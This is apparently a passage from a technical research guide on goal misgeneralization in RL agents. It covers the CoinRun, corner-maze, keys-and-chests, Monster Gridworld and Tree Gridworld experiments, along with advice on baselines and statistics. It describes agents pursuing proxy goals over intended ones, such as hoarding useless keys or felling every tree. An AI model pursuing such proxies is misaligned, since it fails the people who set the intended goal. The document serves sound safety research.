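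Excluding near-ties, scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This average also covers 190 further agents, most of which trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. The agents' choices were therefore largely coherent, but the figure doesn't mean that anyone could have predicted them before training, since each agent's scores come from its own choices.

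Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the walls were also black. But whether shape or colour mattered more depended on the object used in training. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

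Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. After training on a blue diamond and then a red cross, an agent still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. When two successive goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent developed weaker preferences for new ones. For instance, training on a red cross increased the preference for crosses much less in an agent that had already learned to seek a red object of another shape than in an untrained agent. In such cases, reversing the order of the goals could change the final preferences considerably.

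A similar effect occurs in animals. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) mentions that an animal that has learned to associate a light flash with food sometimes fails to learn about a second signal that predicts the food just as well. An experimenter could use this effect to favour a proxy by training the agent on it first. But the first stage would reward the proxy directly, so the result would no longer show that an agent can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards.

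### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million parameters with a list w of ten numbers, then simulates how training would change them.

It represents an object as a list φ with ten entries, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and 0 everywhere else. The simulated agent assigns the object a value

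v = φ · Sw,

where S is a table that determines how strongly training affects each feature and how far training on one feature spills over to others. Given objects a and b, the simulated agent reaches a with probability

e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

Every entry of w starts at the same number, w₀. For each stage of training, the method takes 100 steps of gradient ascent, each of which changes w in the direction that most increases

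J = p + τh(p), with h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

Here p is the probability of reaching the goal object. The entropy h(p) is greatest when p is one half, so the second term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfect. The constant τ sets the strength of this effect. If the training maze contains a worthless second object, the method includes it when calculating p. Each later stage starts from the w that the previous one produced, so early goals can persist.

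Finally, the researchers compare the predicted choices with the real agents' choices and adjust S, τ and w₀ to reduce the difference. Together, S, τ and w₀ contain 57 numbers, which are the same for all 298 agents.

Without a second object, the simulated training settles when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. Writing φ_g for the goal, one stage of training then changes w to

w + [(1/τ − φ_g · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ_g‖²] Sᵀφ_g.

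If an earlier goal shared a feature with the new one, the new goal's value φ_g · Sw is often already high. When it is, the change is small, so the new features gain little.

Brown and Young's fitted parameters include τ = 0.698 and w₀ = −0.372. Training on a red cross raises that object's value from −1.38 to 1.43. The same training gives a blue cross a value of 0.57 and a red ring a value of −1.34. If the simulated agent were offered the blue cross and the red ring, it would reach the cross 58% of the time, the ring 9% and neither 33%.

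Brown and Young measured the errors by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. Assigning equal probability to all three outcomes gave an error of 0.368. When they fitted the method to three-quarters of the training histories and tested it on the rest, its error was 0.153. For comparison, fitting separate scores to each agent's observed choices, which needs 7,152 numbers, gave 0.092. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training had an error of 0.185 on agents with two stages, where assigning equal probabilities gave 0.378.

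When they fitted the method to all the data, it correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. The figure fell to 79.03% when they ignored the episodes in which the agent reached neither object and rescaled the rest. These percentages don't come from held-out agents, so the error of 0.153 is better evidence that the method can predict new cases.

The training history clearly matters, since a version of the method that used only the last stage had an error of 0.207 on held-out histories. The order of the stages seems to matter less, because a version that treated both stages as simultaneous had an error of 0.155, almost as low as the full method's. S comes from the choices of agents that Brown and Young had already trained, so the method can predict the effect of a new sequence of goals in their mazes, but it can't be used to work out S for a new game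 without first training agents there.

### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

The two mazes differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results.

| | Langosco and colleagues | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells, varied textures | 8 by 8 cells |
| Agent's image | 64 by 64 pixels, 2–3 pixels across a cell in the largest mazes | 128 by 128 pixels, 16 across a cell |
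| Training goal | Yellow line | 12 combinations of colour and shape |
| Colour channels | Yellow fills two, red fills one | Red, blue and green fill one each |
| Training | 200 million steps, residual convolutional network | 3 million steps per stage, smaller convolutional network |
| Test | One pair of objects | 276 pairs |

Object size is the most obvious difference. An agent can hardly learn a shape from two pixels, while 16 by 16 pixels are enough to tell a cross from a ring. Small objects probably favoured colour over shape in the original maze, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents mostly chose the yellow gem over the red line even when they could see both shapes.

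Colour channels seem to matter more, though they don't obviously explain Brown and Young's result. Red and blue fill different channels, so an agent that found red crosses through the red channel alone should have ignored blue crosses. The colour of the floor may explain why it didn't. An object shows up in a channel whenever it is brighter or darker there than its surroundings. Brown and Young's walls are black, so their floor must be lighter. On a white floor, a red cross and a blue cross would both appear as a dark cross in the green channel, and an agent using that channel would generalize by shape. On the black backgrounds that Ramanauskas and Şimşek used, neither cross would appear in that channel. Changing only the colour of the floor would test this explanation.

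The choice of objects also affects which goal the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues used one pair of shapes and one pair of colours, and Brown and Young's result with a red diamond shows that an agent can follow colour over shape in their maze as well. The two studies also used different networks and lengths of training, and neither varied these separately.

Convolutional networks do not always prefer shape. Brown and Young cite earlier studies that found a preference for shape over colour, but Scimeca and colleagues found the reverse. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes tests with pictures that combine one object's shape with another's surface, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always identified the object by its shape, while networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had a texture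 bias of 57.1% to 82.8%, depending on their design.

### What to predict and what to pilot

A designer can often predict which goal a change will favor. Making the proxy larger, repeating it in the input, or giving it a feature that an earlier stage of training rewarded should make the agent more likely to learn it. It is much harder to predict which goal the agent will learn when neither has a clear advantage, or what a particular training run will produce.

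The easiest check is to look at the levels as the agent receives them, at the same resolution and one colour channel at a time. This would have revealed the missing lines before anyone trained an agent.

The designer can also train a separate network on each feature alone and compare how long the networks take to learn. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports that networks needed by far the most passes through the data to learn from symbols, the more abstract feature, and favoured the simpler feature when both were present. Such comparisons can miss a proxy when there are several. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes a measure of availability that fails to detect a shortcut if the network learns another one sooner. The same problem could arise in an environment like CoinRun, which has several proxies near the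 right-hand wall.

After that, the designer has to train agents on the actual pair of goals, with several seeds. Even if a quarter of agents would learn the intended goal, there is about a 6% chance that all of the first ten would learn the proxy. Detecting rarer outcomes takes far more runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on a white line, and only one of the highly capable agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

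The pilot also needs a baseline for how often the agent reaches an object by accident. In the small mazes, an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time. An agent that pursues only one object may therefore still reach the other first in about a fifth of episodes.

Small mazes make pilot experiments practical. One training run took Ramanauskas and Şimşek about 40 minutes of GPU time, compared with 40 hours in the original maze. But changing the background alone altered their agents' preferences, so the designer should repeat the pilot with a few seeds in the final environment.

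## Moving the reward from its usual place in CoinRun and the corner maze

Langosco and colleagues produced the two best-known demonstrations of goal misgeneralization by moving the reward from its usual place. They moved the coin in CoinRun and, in a maze, the cheese that had always been in the upper right corner. Repeating either experiment takes fairly few resources, but the scores are easy to misread because an agent heading for the usual place often runs into the reward on its way.

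### Procgen and its levels

Both games belong to Procgen, a suite of 16 small video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. A program generates each level's layout, obstacles and background from a number called a seed. The same seed always produces the same level, so an experimenter can reserve some levels for testing and give two agents identical levels. In every game, the agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and chooses from 15 actions.

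Generated levels provide the diverse training that goal misgeneralization requires, but agents need many of them. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, those trained on small sets did much worse on new levels in almost every game. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In another experiment, agents always played the same levels in the same order. They became competent at the first several, but a test with levels in random order showed they had learned almost nothing general.

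CoinRun predates the rest of the suite. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) designed it for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, where they found substantial memorization when agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and some even with 16,000. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels.

### Building the CoinRun experiment

The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past crates, saws, chasms and enemies that pace back and forth to reach the coin at the far right. Touching a saw or an enemy, or falling into a chasm, kills the character and ends the episode. Reaching the coin gives the reward of 10 and also ends the episode. Otherwise, the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Dying carries no penalty beyond missing the coin's reward.

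The ordinary game serves as the training environment. The agent's network has a shared convolutional part that processes the image, with separate feedforward parts on top for the actor and the critic. It has no memory and receives only the current image, so it cannot react to a coin that has gone out of view. Langosco and colleagues trained it by Proximal Policy Optimization with these settings:

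| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 100,000, on the "hard" setting | Variety of layouts |
| Training steps | 200 million | Amount of experience |
| Discount factor γ | 0.999 | Weight of later rewards |
| λ | 0.95 | Balance between observed rewards and the critic's estimates |
| Learning rate | 0.0005, with the Adam optimizer | Size of each update |
| Steps per round | 256 in each copy of the game | Experience gathered before an update |
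| Copies of the game | 64 for each of 4 workers | Games running in parallel |
| Use of each round | 3 passes, each in 8 batches | How often the algorithm reuses experience |
| Clip range | 0.2 | Limit on how far an update can shift the policy |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01 | Incentive to keep trying different actions |

They also rescaled the rewards during training. The high discount factor suits the length of CoinRun's levels, which took an optimal agent between 50 and 500 steps to finish in the original version. With γ at 0.999, a coin 500 steps away is worth about 6 of its 10 points, but with γ at 0.99 it would be worth less than 0.1 points.

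One training run took about 30 hours on a single V100 GPU. For a shorter pilot, Cobbe and colleagues recommend Procgen's "easy" setting with 25 million steps, which took them about 3 GPU hours.

Langosco and colleagues tested the agent, without further training, with the coin in a random accessible place. They published the changed game in procgenAISC, a modified version of Procgen. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), training their agent on the coinrun environment and testing it on coinrun_aisc. The original Procgen installs with a single command, according to OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), but procgenAISC can be harder to install. The blog post *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024) describes trouble with build tools and missing documentation when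 compiling it from source.

An experimenter could also implement the change independently, as Shah and colleagues did. They chose the coin's horizontal position as a percentage of the level's length, then dropped the coin until it landed on something solid. They used the first 10⁸ − 1 levels for training and later ones for testing, so the agent never trained on a test layout.

In the changed levels, the agent sometimes jumps over the coin on its way to the right-hand end. The episode continues because the agent hasn't touched the coin, and it may then keep jumping against the wall until time runs out, earning nothing. Shah and colleagues saw the same behaviour in an agent that had memory and was trained with a different algorithm, V-MPO, so the result does not depend on the original agent's details.

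### Building the corner maze

The maze experiment uses the same network and training settings. The agent controls a mouse that can move up, down, left or right, and the other 11 actions do nothing. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, which otherwise ends after 500 steps.

Procgen generates its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with every cell walled off from its neighbours. It considers the walls in random order and removes a wall only if the cells on either side are not yet connected. In the finished maze, there is exactly one route between any two cells that doesn't double back on itself.

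The ordinary maze game puts the cheese in a random place, so the experimenter changes the training levels and leaves the test levels alone, the reverse of CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues tested their agent in the ordinary game, it went to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese elsewhere.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured this behaviour directly in their own version of the maze. They tested each agent on 256 levels that separated the goals, scoring it on the proxy as well as the cheese. An agent earned the proxy point the first time it reached the usual corner. The scores suggested that agents which failed to get the cheese were still skilled enough to reach the corner. The cheese score alone is less informative, since a mouse stuck against a wall also fails to get the cheese. Anyone who would rather not compile procgenAISC can try *jaxgmg*, an unfinished code library for studying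 goal misgeneralization that can also generate mazes.

### Collecting the coin by accident

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the CoinRun experiment in *CoinRun*, a paper about a proposed remedy called ACE. They trained a standard agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. In testing, it collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. Each coin was worth 10 points, so the average reward was 5.9.

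As in the corridor example, a policy can collect many coins without pursuing them. Armstrong and colleagues also tested a baseline that chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right, and it collected the coin in 55.50% of levels. A coin on the ground is often in the path of an agent moving right, and a random jump may reach one on a ledge.

A policy can sometimes reach the reward without seeing the level. Cobbe and colleagues trained policies with the image masked out to find the trivially achievable score in each Procgen game. In ordinary CoinRun the blind policy scored 5 out of 10, so it reached the coin at the end in about half of the levels. In the ordinary maze, on the hard setting, the score was 4 out of 10. Some of these mazes are only 3 by 3 cells, so a wandering mouse has a good chance of finding the cheese in them.

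### The invisible-coin baseline

A better way to measure accidental collection is to test the same agent with an invisible coin. The experimenter removes the coin from the image, but collecting it still gives the reward and ends the episode. The agent cannot steer towards a coin it cannot see, so every invisible coin it collects is an accident. This is a fairer comparison than a policy that moves at random, because the agent is still just as skilled at running and jumping.

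Shah and colleagues ran this test on their agent and found nearly identical rewards whether the coin was visible or not. They averaged over ten training seeds, testing each on 1,000 episodes per condition. With that many episodes, chance alone could easily produce a difference of about one percentage point, so they could have missed a slight attraction to the coin, but not a strong one.

Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy that ignored the coin would miss it and reach the end of the level. They used this as a baseline for an experiment that mixed moved coins into training. Even the agent trained only with the coin at the end did this less often than the baseline, so it did not ignore the coin completely.

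The agent may have turned slightly towards the coin when it was close. But Langosco and colleagues counted how often the agent reached the end without the coin, and an agent can also lower that count by dying. For example, one policy might collect the coin in 55 of 100 levels, reach the end without it in 40 and die in 5. Another might also collect it in 55, but reach the end without it in only 35 and die in 10. The second policy has the lower count although it collects no more coins. Anyone repeating the experiment should report all three outcomes for both the visible and the invisible coin.

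### What a gap of 3.63 points means

Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent beat their baseline by 3.63 percentage points. Whether chance could explain this depends on the number of test levels. If each policy plays n independent levels, the standard error of the difference between their collection rates is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n],

where p₁ is 0.5913 and p₂ is 0.5550. The standard error is the typical size of the error from testing on a limited sample. A gap of about two standard errors is the usual minimum for ruling out chance with some confidence.

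| Levels per policy | Standard error, percentage points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.21 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.70 | 5.2 |
| 50,000 | 0.31 | 11.6 |

With 1,000 levels for each policy, the gap could easily be chance, and it would reach two standard errors only at about 1,500. Armstrong and colleagues tested their standard agent on 50,000 levels. If the baseline played as many, the random choice of levels cannot explain the gap. But the calculation doesn't cover differences between training runs, and an agent trained with a different seed might collect noticeably more or fewer coins.

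Even a real gap doesn't show that the agent is pursuing the coin, because the two policies also differ in skill. An agent running right collects a coin only if it survives as far as the coin and then touches it in passing. If both policies touch 70% of the coins whose position they reach, the baseline would have to reach the coin's position in 79% of levels and the trained agent in 84% to produce the observed rates. Surviving slightly more often would then explain the entire gap. Armstrong and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that the agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

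The gap could also be the net result of larger effects that partly cancel out. A trained agent probably survives much longer than one that jumps at random, but it may also clear obstacles in a way that carries it over coins the random policy would hit. A comparison with a random policy can't separate these effects. Armstrong and colleagues note that their baseline differs from the one Langosco and colleagues used, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

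### Whether the agent ignores the coin

The strongest evidence that the agent isn't pursuing the coin is what it does after missing it. In an episode that Armstrong and colleagues illustrate, the standard agent jumps against the right-hand wall while the coin is still visible behind the agent. An agent whose main goal was the coin would turn back, since the level offers nothing else to gain. In this sense, it is fair to say that the agent ignores the coin.

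It is harder to show that the coin has no effect on the agent at all. Langosco and colleagues found that the coin's presence made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates, but the critic doesn't choose the actions. In the 2021 account of the experiments, jbkjr and Langosco looked for parts of the network that responded to coins and found that the network seemed sensitive to the coin, although they could not tell exactly how.

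Trinh and colleagues concluded instead that their agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. They had wanted the agent to ask an expert for help when it was uncertain, and expected it to ask when it encountered a coin in an unusual place. It rarely did, and mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and the level did not end as usual.

To see how much the requests for help could improve, they trained additional policies on the test levels to decide at each step whether the agent or the expert should act. They then examined these policies' behavior to learn why the agent had not asked for help at the moved coin. One policy, which received the game's image, called on the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Another received only the agent's internal representation of the image, from the network's second-to-last layer. It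 called on the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and it seemed to respond to ledges instead of coins.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the coin was hard to detect from the agent's internal state. Many of the coins lay on ledges, so calling for help near ledges worked well without any information about the coin. The internal state may therefore have contained a weak signal of the coin that the additional policy didn't use. Training a small classifier to detect the coin from the same internal state would test this more directly.

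For most purposes, the size of the coin's effect matters more than whether it is exactly zero. Let V be the agent's collection rate with a visible coin, I its rate with an invisible one, and T the rate of an agent trained on levels with moved coins. The ratio

(V − I) / (T − I)

is 0 if seeing the coin makes no difference and 1 if the agent does as well as one trained to seek it. If V were 60%, I 57% and T 90%, the ratio would be 0.09. It would then be wrong to say that the agent was blind to the coin, but still reasonable to say that it was not pursuing it.

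Using the same levels for V and I makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose that in 10,000 levels the agent collects the coin only when it is visible in 600 and only when it is invisible in 400. The collection rates then differ by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about √(600 + 400) / 10,000, or 0.32 points. With two independent sets of levels and collection rates near 60%, the standard error would be 0.69 points. Some levels will differ in each direction even if the coin doesn't attract the agent, because a small change to the image can change one action and so the rest of the episode. If the coin does attract the agent, it would collect only the visible coin in more levels than it collects only the invisible one.

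### Placing the reward off the agent's route

A baseline corrects for accidents, but it is better to have few of them. In CoinRun, the coin should lie where an agent running to the end won't touch it. Dropping the coin onto the nearest solid surface, as Shah and colleagues did, often puts it in the agent's path. A side platform that requires a detour works better if the agent's normal jumps don't land there.

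The clearest place for the coin is to the left of the starting point, as in the corridor. CoinRun normally starts the character at the far left, so the experimenter has to move the start as well as the coin. The coin should be close enough to appear in the first image, since the agent has no memory and won't see the coin again after running to the right. To check that the new starting point doesn't confuse the agent, the experimenter can also start the agent there with the coin at its usual end of the level.

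The experimenter can find suitable randomly generated levels by having several agents from other training runs play each candidate with an invisible coin, and keeping those where the agents hardly ever touch it. If no agent touches the coin in 20 runs, the true rate of accidental contact could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. With 100 such runs, the limit falls to 3%. An agent trained with moved coins should also play these levels, to confirm that the coin is within reach.

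The experimenter should not choose levels based on how the agent under test performs in them. If the experimenter keeps only levels where this agent missed a visible coin, its failure in those levels can't count as a result, because they were selected for it. Some levels will also pass the trial by luck, so the experimenter needs fresh runs to measure the final baseline.

In the maze, the experimenter can ensure without running any trials that the mouse won't reach the cheese by accident on its way to the corner. A maze generated with Kruskal's algorithm has only one direct route from the mouse to the corner, so a short program can trace that route and put the cheese on a side branch. If the cheese is instead placed uniformly at random in any free cell except the start, the chance of an accident is the number of cells the mouse enters on its route divided by the number of cells where the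 cheese could be. For example, if the route covers 40 of 200 possible cells, the chance is 20%.

An agent that has reached the corner can still wander into the cheese afterwards, even if the cheese is well placed. The 500-step limit leaves plenty of time for this, especially in a small maze. In the 5-by-5 mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, a trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object and a randomly moving one took 96, so even the random agent usually got there before time ran out. Recording which the agent reaches first, the cheese or the corner, avoids this problem. In CoinRun, the same rule would count an episode as a miss if the agent reaches the end before the coin, regardless of what it touches afterwards.

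These choices make the agent's preference easier to see, but they also raise the failure rate, because they remove the levels where running to the usual place also earns the reward. An experimenter who wants to know how often the agent fails when the coin is in a random accessible place should therefore test it on unselected levels too, and report the two failure rates separately.

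## Subgoals that stop being useful: keys, shields and trees

In the keys and chests environment, the proxy is collecting keys, a subgoal that stops being useful once the agent has all the keys it needs. Failures of this kind are usually partial, because an agent that overvalues the subgoal still earns some of the reward.

### Barnett's proposal

Matthew Barnett proposed the game of keys and chests in 2019, a few days after Hubinger called for experiments of this kind. The agent moves around a maze and picks up any key it touches. If it reaches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens, and the key and chest disappear. Any key fits any chest, the agent can carry any number of keys, and reaching a chest without a key has no effect. Only opening a chest earns a reward.

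Barnett's training levels would have many more chests than keys. An agent that looked for the next key would nearly always run into a chest on the way, so it could do well without searching for chests. During testing, keys would outnumber chests. Barnett predicted that the agent would then spend all its time collecting keys and earn nothing. To show that it was still competent, he suggested using a much larger maze than any in training. He also wanted to compare the agent with two hand-written programs, one optimal for collecting keys and the other for opening chests.

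He liked the game partly because it resembled human evolution. Calories were scarce for our ancestors, and people still crave them now that they are plentiful, sometimes enough to harm their ability to reproduce. One reader pointed out that the reverse also happens. Sunlight and company used to be abundant, so people who lack them today may suffer without making much effort to get them. The game's chests are likewise so common in training that the agent may never learn to look for them.

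Another reader doubted that the experiment would work if the agent could see the whole maze, because it might learn to go to the nearest key and then the nearest chest, which would also work well at test time. If the agent saw only the 5-by-5 area around it, it would have to explore, and taking every key in sight would be a good habit in training.

### Building the game

Langosco and colleagues built the game by adapting Heist, another of the Procgen games. Their training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and their test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The reward was the same in both. At test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it also spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game draws in the top right corner of the image, while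 chests remained unopened.

The result was milder than Barnett had predicted, because the agent opened some chests. Langosco and colleagues describe its apparent goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a simpler version on the same 13-by-13 grid as their cheese mazes. The agent sees the whole grid, and the failure still occurred when nearly all the training levels had few keys, so the failure does not require a restricted view. They trained each agent for 400 million steps, twice as long as in their other environments. A run with the simplest training method took about an hour on one A100 GPU.

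### Counting the useful keys

In this version, a level with k keys and c chests ends when the agent has opened as many chests as it can, which is the smaller of k and c, or after 128 steps. Each chest gives a reward of 1. If the agent opens m chests at steps s₁, s₂, …, s_m, its return is

γ^(s₁−1) + γ^(s₂−1) + … + γ^(s_m−1),

where the discount factor γ is 0.999. Each step of delay therefore costs about 0.1% of a chest's reward.

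With 3 keys and 10 chests, as in training, the agent can open three chests and needs all three keys to do so. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it can again open three chests, but seven of the keys are surplus.

To see what the surplus costs, suppose that the agent always needs five steps to get from one object to the next.

| Level | Route | Chests opened at steps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | One key, then one chest, and so on | 10, 20, 30 | 2.944 |
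| 3 keys, 10 chests | All keys before any chest | 20, 25, 30 | 2.929 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | One key, then one chest, and so on | 10, 20, 30 | 2.944 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | All keys before the last chest | 10, 20, 65 | 2.910 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | All keys before any chest | 55, 60, 65 | 2.828 |

In the training level, an agent must collect all three keys before it can open its third chest. So every agent that finishes the level collects all the keys before opening the last chest, even if its only goal is to open chests. In the test level, an agent that still collects all the keys before opening the last chest takes a 35-step detour for seven useless keys.

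Collecting all ten keys before the last chest lowers the return by only about 1%, and collecting them before any chest lowers it by about 4%. The time limit can lower the return far more. If the objects were 12 steps apart, an agent that took one key at a time would open its third chest at step 72. An agent that collected every key before the last chest would run out of time with only two chests open, and one that collected every key before any chest would earn nothing.

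To calculate the regret in a real level, where distances vary, the experimenter has to find the best route. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this by brute force. With 10 keys and 3 chests, there are 720 ways to choose three keys in order, 6 ways to order the chests, and 5 ways to interleave them so that the agent always has a key when it reaches a chest. This gives 21,600 routes. Their program works out the shortest path between every pair of objects, adds up the steps along each route and keeps the highest return.

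### Other explanations for collecting the surplus keys

Collecting surplus keys sacrifices so little reward that it is weak evidence of how strongly the agent prefers keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the proxy as a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, where η is between 0 and 1. If η is close to 1, this is almost the intended goal. In the example with five-step gaps, an agent pursuing this proxy would get more reward by collecting all ten keys before opening the last chest than by taking one key at a time, even if a key were worth only 0.5% as much as a chest. The level ends when the last chest opens, so even a slight preference for keys gives the agent a reason to delay opening it.

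The agent also never encountered a useless key in training, so it may have learned to take every key because this was always right. A loss of about 1% at test would be easy to overlook in a reinforcement-learning experiment. But Langosco and colleagues report that the average return was much lower at test than in training. A few detours wouldn't cause such a drop unless the agent ran out of time. Either the agent often left chests unopened, or the test levels had fewer chests that it could open.

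An agent that chases the keys in its inventory would leave chests unopened. This looks more like confusion than a goal, because the agent is treating a picture of keys it already has as keys it could still collect. But it heads for this picture while there are real chests to open, as one would expect if key-shaped objects attracted it more than chests did, so the behaviour also fits the proxy.

The inventory display also changes between training and test, along with the ratio of keys to chests. When keys are scarce, the inventory never holds many of them, but at test the agent can see a long row of keys that it never saw in training. An experimenter could fix this by showing the inventory as a number or leaving it out of the image. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the agent separate grids for the keys in the maze and the keys in its inventory, which makes them harder to confuse. Their agents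 still collected too many keys, so the failure probably doesn't depend on the two being easy to confuse.

The agent may have learned too little about chests, rather than learned to value keys too highly. It rarely had to search for a chest in training, so it may be bad at finding one when there are only a few. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found what seems to be a similar problem in reverse, where agents trained only on levels with many keys and few chests did not do well on levels with few keys and many chests. Changing the ratio can evidently hurt an agent even when the new levels don't penalize collecting every key.

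One control would be a level with three keys near the start, three distant chests and no other keys. If the agent collects the keys and goes directly to the chests, it can find the chests. The experimenter can then add seven more keys to the same level and see whether the agent puts off opening the chests. This would also help distinguish Langosco and colleagues' description from a slightly different one, that the agent collects all the keys first and then opens all the chests.

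### Shields after the monsters are gone

Shah and colleagues separate a subgoal from the goal without changing the levels. Their Monster Gridworld is a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 each time it collides with a monster while it has no shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The monsters chase the agent, and on each turn they have a 20% chance of moving twice, so it can't simply outrun them.

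The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone. Five shields are enough to destroy all five monsters, but the agent can carry up to ten.

Shah and colleagues trained ten agents on episodes of 25 steps, ten on episodes of 100 and ten on episodes of 200, each for at least 3 billion steps in total. They discarded the best and worst agent in each group, then tested each of the other eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps, regardless of the episode length it had trained on.

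Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent trained only on episodes of that length can do well whether it prefers shields all the time or only when there are monsters. Shah and colleagues describe these as the two ends of a spectrum of goals. At test, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters with most of the episode left. Those trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields, and ended up with more shields and fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps. They didn't ignore apples altogether, which places them somewhere in the middle of the spectrum.

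Training on 100 steps was enough to fix this. These agents had experienced the game without monsters and behaved almost identically to agents trained on 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as a randomly moving agent, which suggests they did so mostly by accident.

The experiment needs no second level generator, since the test is the same game played for longer. The first 25 steps of each test episode are like training, so they provide a built-in comparison. The agent might still behave oddly only because it has never played for so long. To check this, an experimenter could start a new episode without monsters and stop it after 25 steps. If the agent still prefers shields, the length of the episode isn't the cause.

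### Felling the last tree

In Tree Gridworld, also by Shah and colleagues, there is no separate test. The agent lives in a 10-by-10 grid with ten trees, earns 1 point for each tree it fells, and keeps learning without the world ever being reset. New trees grow, but more slowly when few are left. If n trees are standing and n is less than 10, the chance that a new one appears is

r = max(r_min, r_max × log(1 + n) / log(1 + 10)),

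where r_max is 0.3 and r_min is one in a million. If this chance applies at every step, the average waits are as follows.

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 steps |
| 5 | 0.224 | 4.5 steps |
| 1 | 0.087 | 11.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps |

Growth slows only moderately as the number of trees falls from nine to one, then almost stops when the last tree is gone. An agent that left one tree standing and felled each new one would get a tree about every 12 steps indefinitely. Felling the last tree gains 1 point but gives up nearly all of these future trees.

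The researchers ran 256 copies of the world in parallel and tracked the agent's "affinity" for trees, which compares it with a policy that moves at random and a greedy one that always goes for trees. For each number of trees, they ran the agent for 200 steps in a world where a new tree immediately replaced each felled one. If ρ is the agent's return, its affinity is

(ρ − ρ_random) / (ρ_greedy − ρ_random),

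so 0 means that it does no better than chance and 1 that it fells trees as fast as the greedy policy. Replacing the trees at once makes it possible to measure how eagerly the agent fells them at each level of scarcity, without the number changing during the measurement.

At first the agent moved almost at random and rarely felled a tree, so most worlds had all ten. Its reward rose as it got better at felling trees, but it also felled them when only one to three were left. Soon most worlds had no trees, and the agent got almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the last few trees alone, and both the trees and its reward recovered. By the end, it had almost no affinity for trees when there were six or fewer and a strong affinity when there were seven or more. Most worlds then had six to nine trees.

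Shah and colleagues show one randomly chosen run and say that other seeds produced the same pattern. When they set r_min to zero, so that nothing could grow in an empty world, the agent still felled every tree and there was no recovery. With r_min at one in a million, 256 empty worlds together would produce a new tree about every 3,900 steps, which gives the agent something to learn from.

To count this as goal misgeneralization, the researchers treat everything the agent has experienced so far as its training data. Until the first peak in reward, the agent was so bad at felling trees that getting better at it always increased its reward. Its experience was therefore consistent with two goals, felling trees sustainably and felling them as fast as possible. As the agent improved, it made trees scarce, and under scarcity the two goals require different behavior. The agents in Monster Gridworld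 also cause the change themselves, by destroying the monsters, but the researchers fix the length of training there and so decide whether the agents can learn from what happens afterwards.

The classification is debatable. A critic could call the deforestation an ordinary mistake by an agent that was still learning. Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that a little tuning be enough for the agent to do the intended task well, and this agent took a long time to learn restraint. But it had hardly any trees to learn from, so the delay doesn't show that restraint was difficult to learn. To help settle whether a little tuning is enough, researchers could take a copy of the agent from just before the collapse and tune it in worlds that still have a few trees.

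### Graded failures and clean misses

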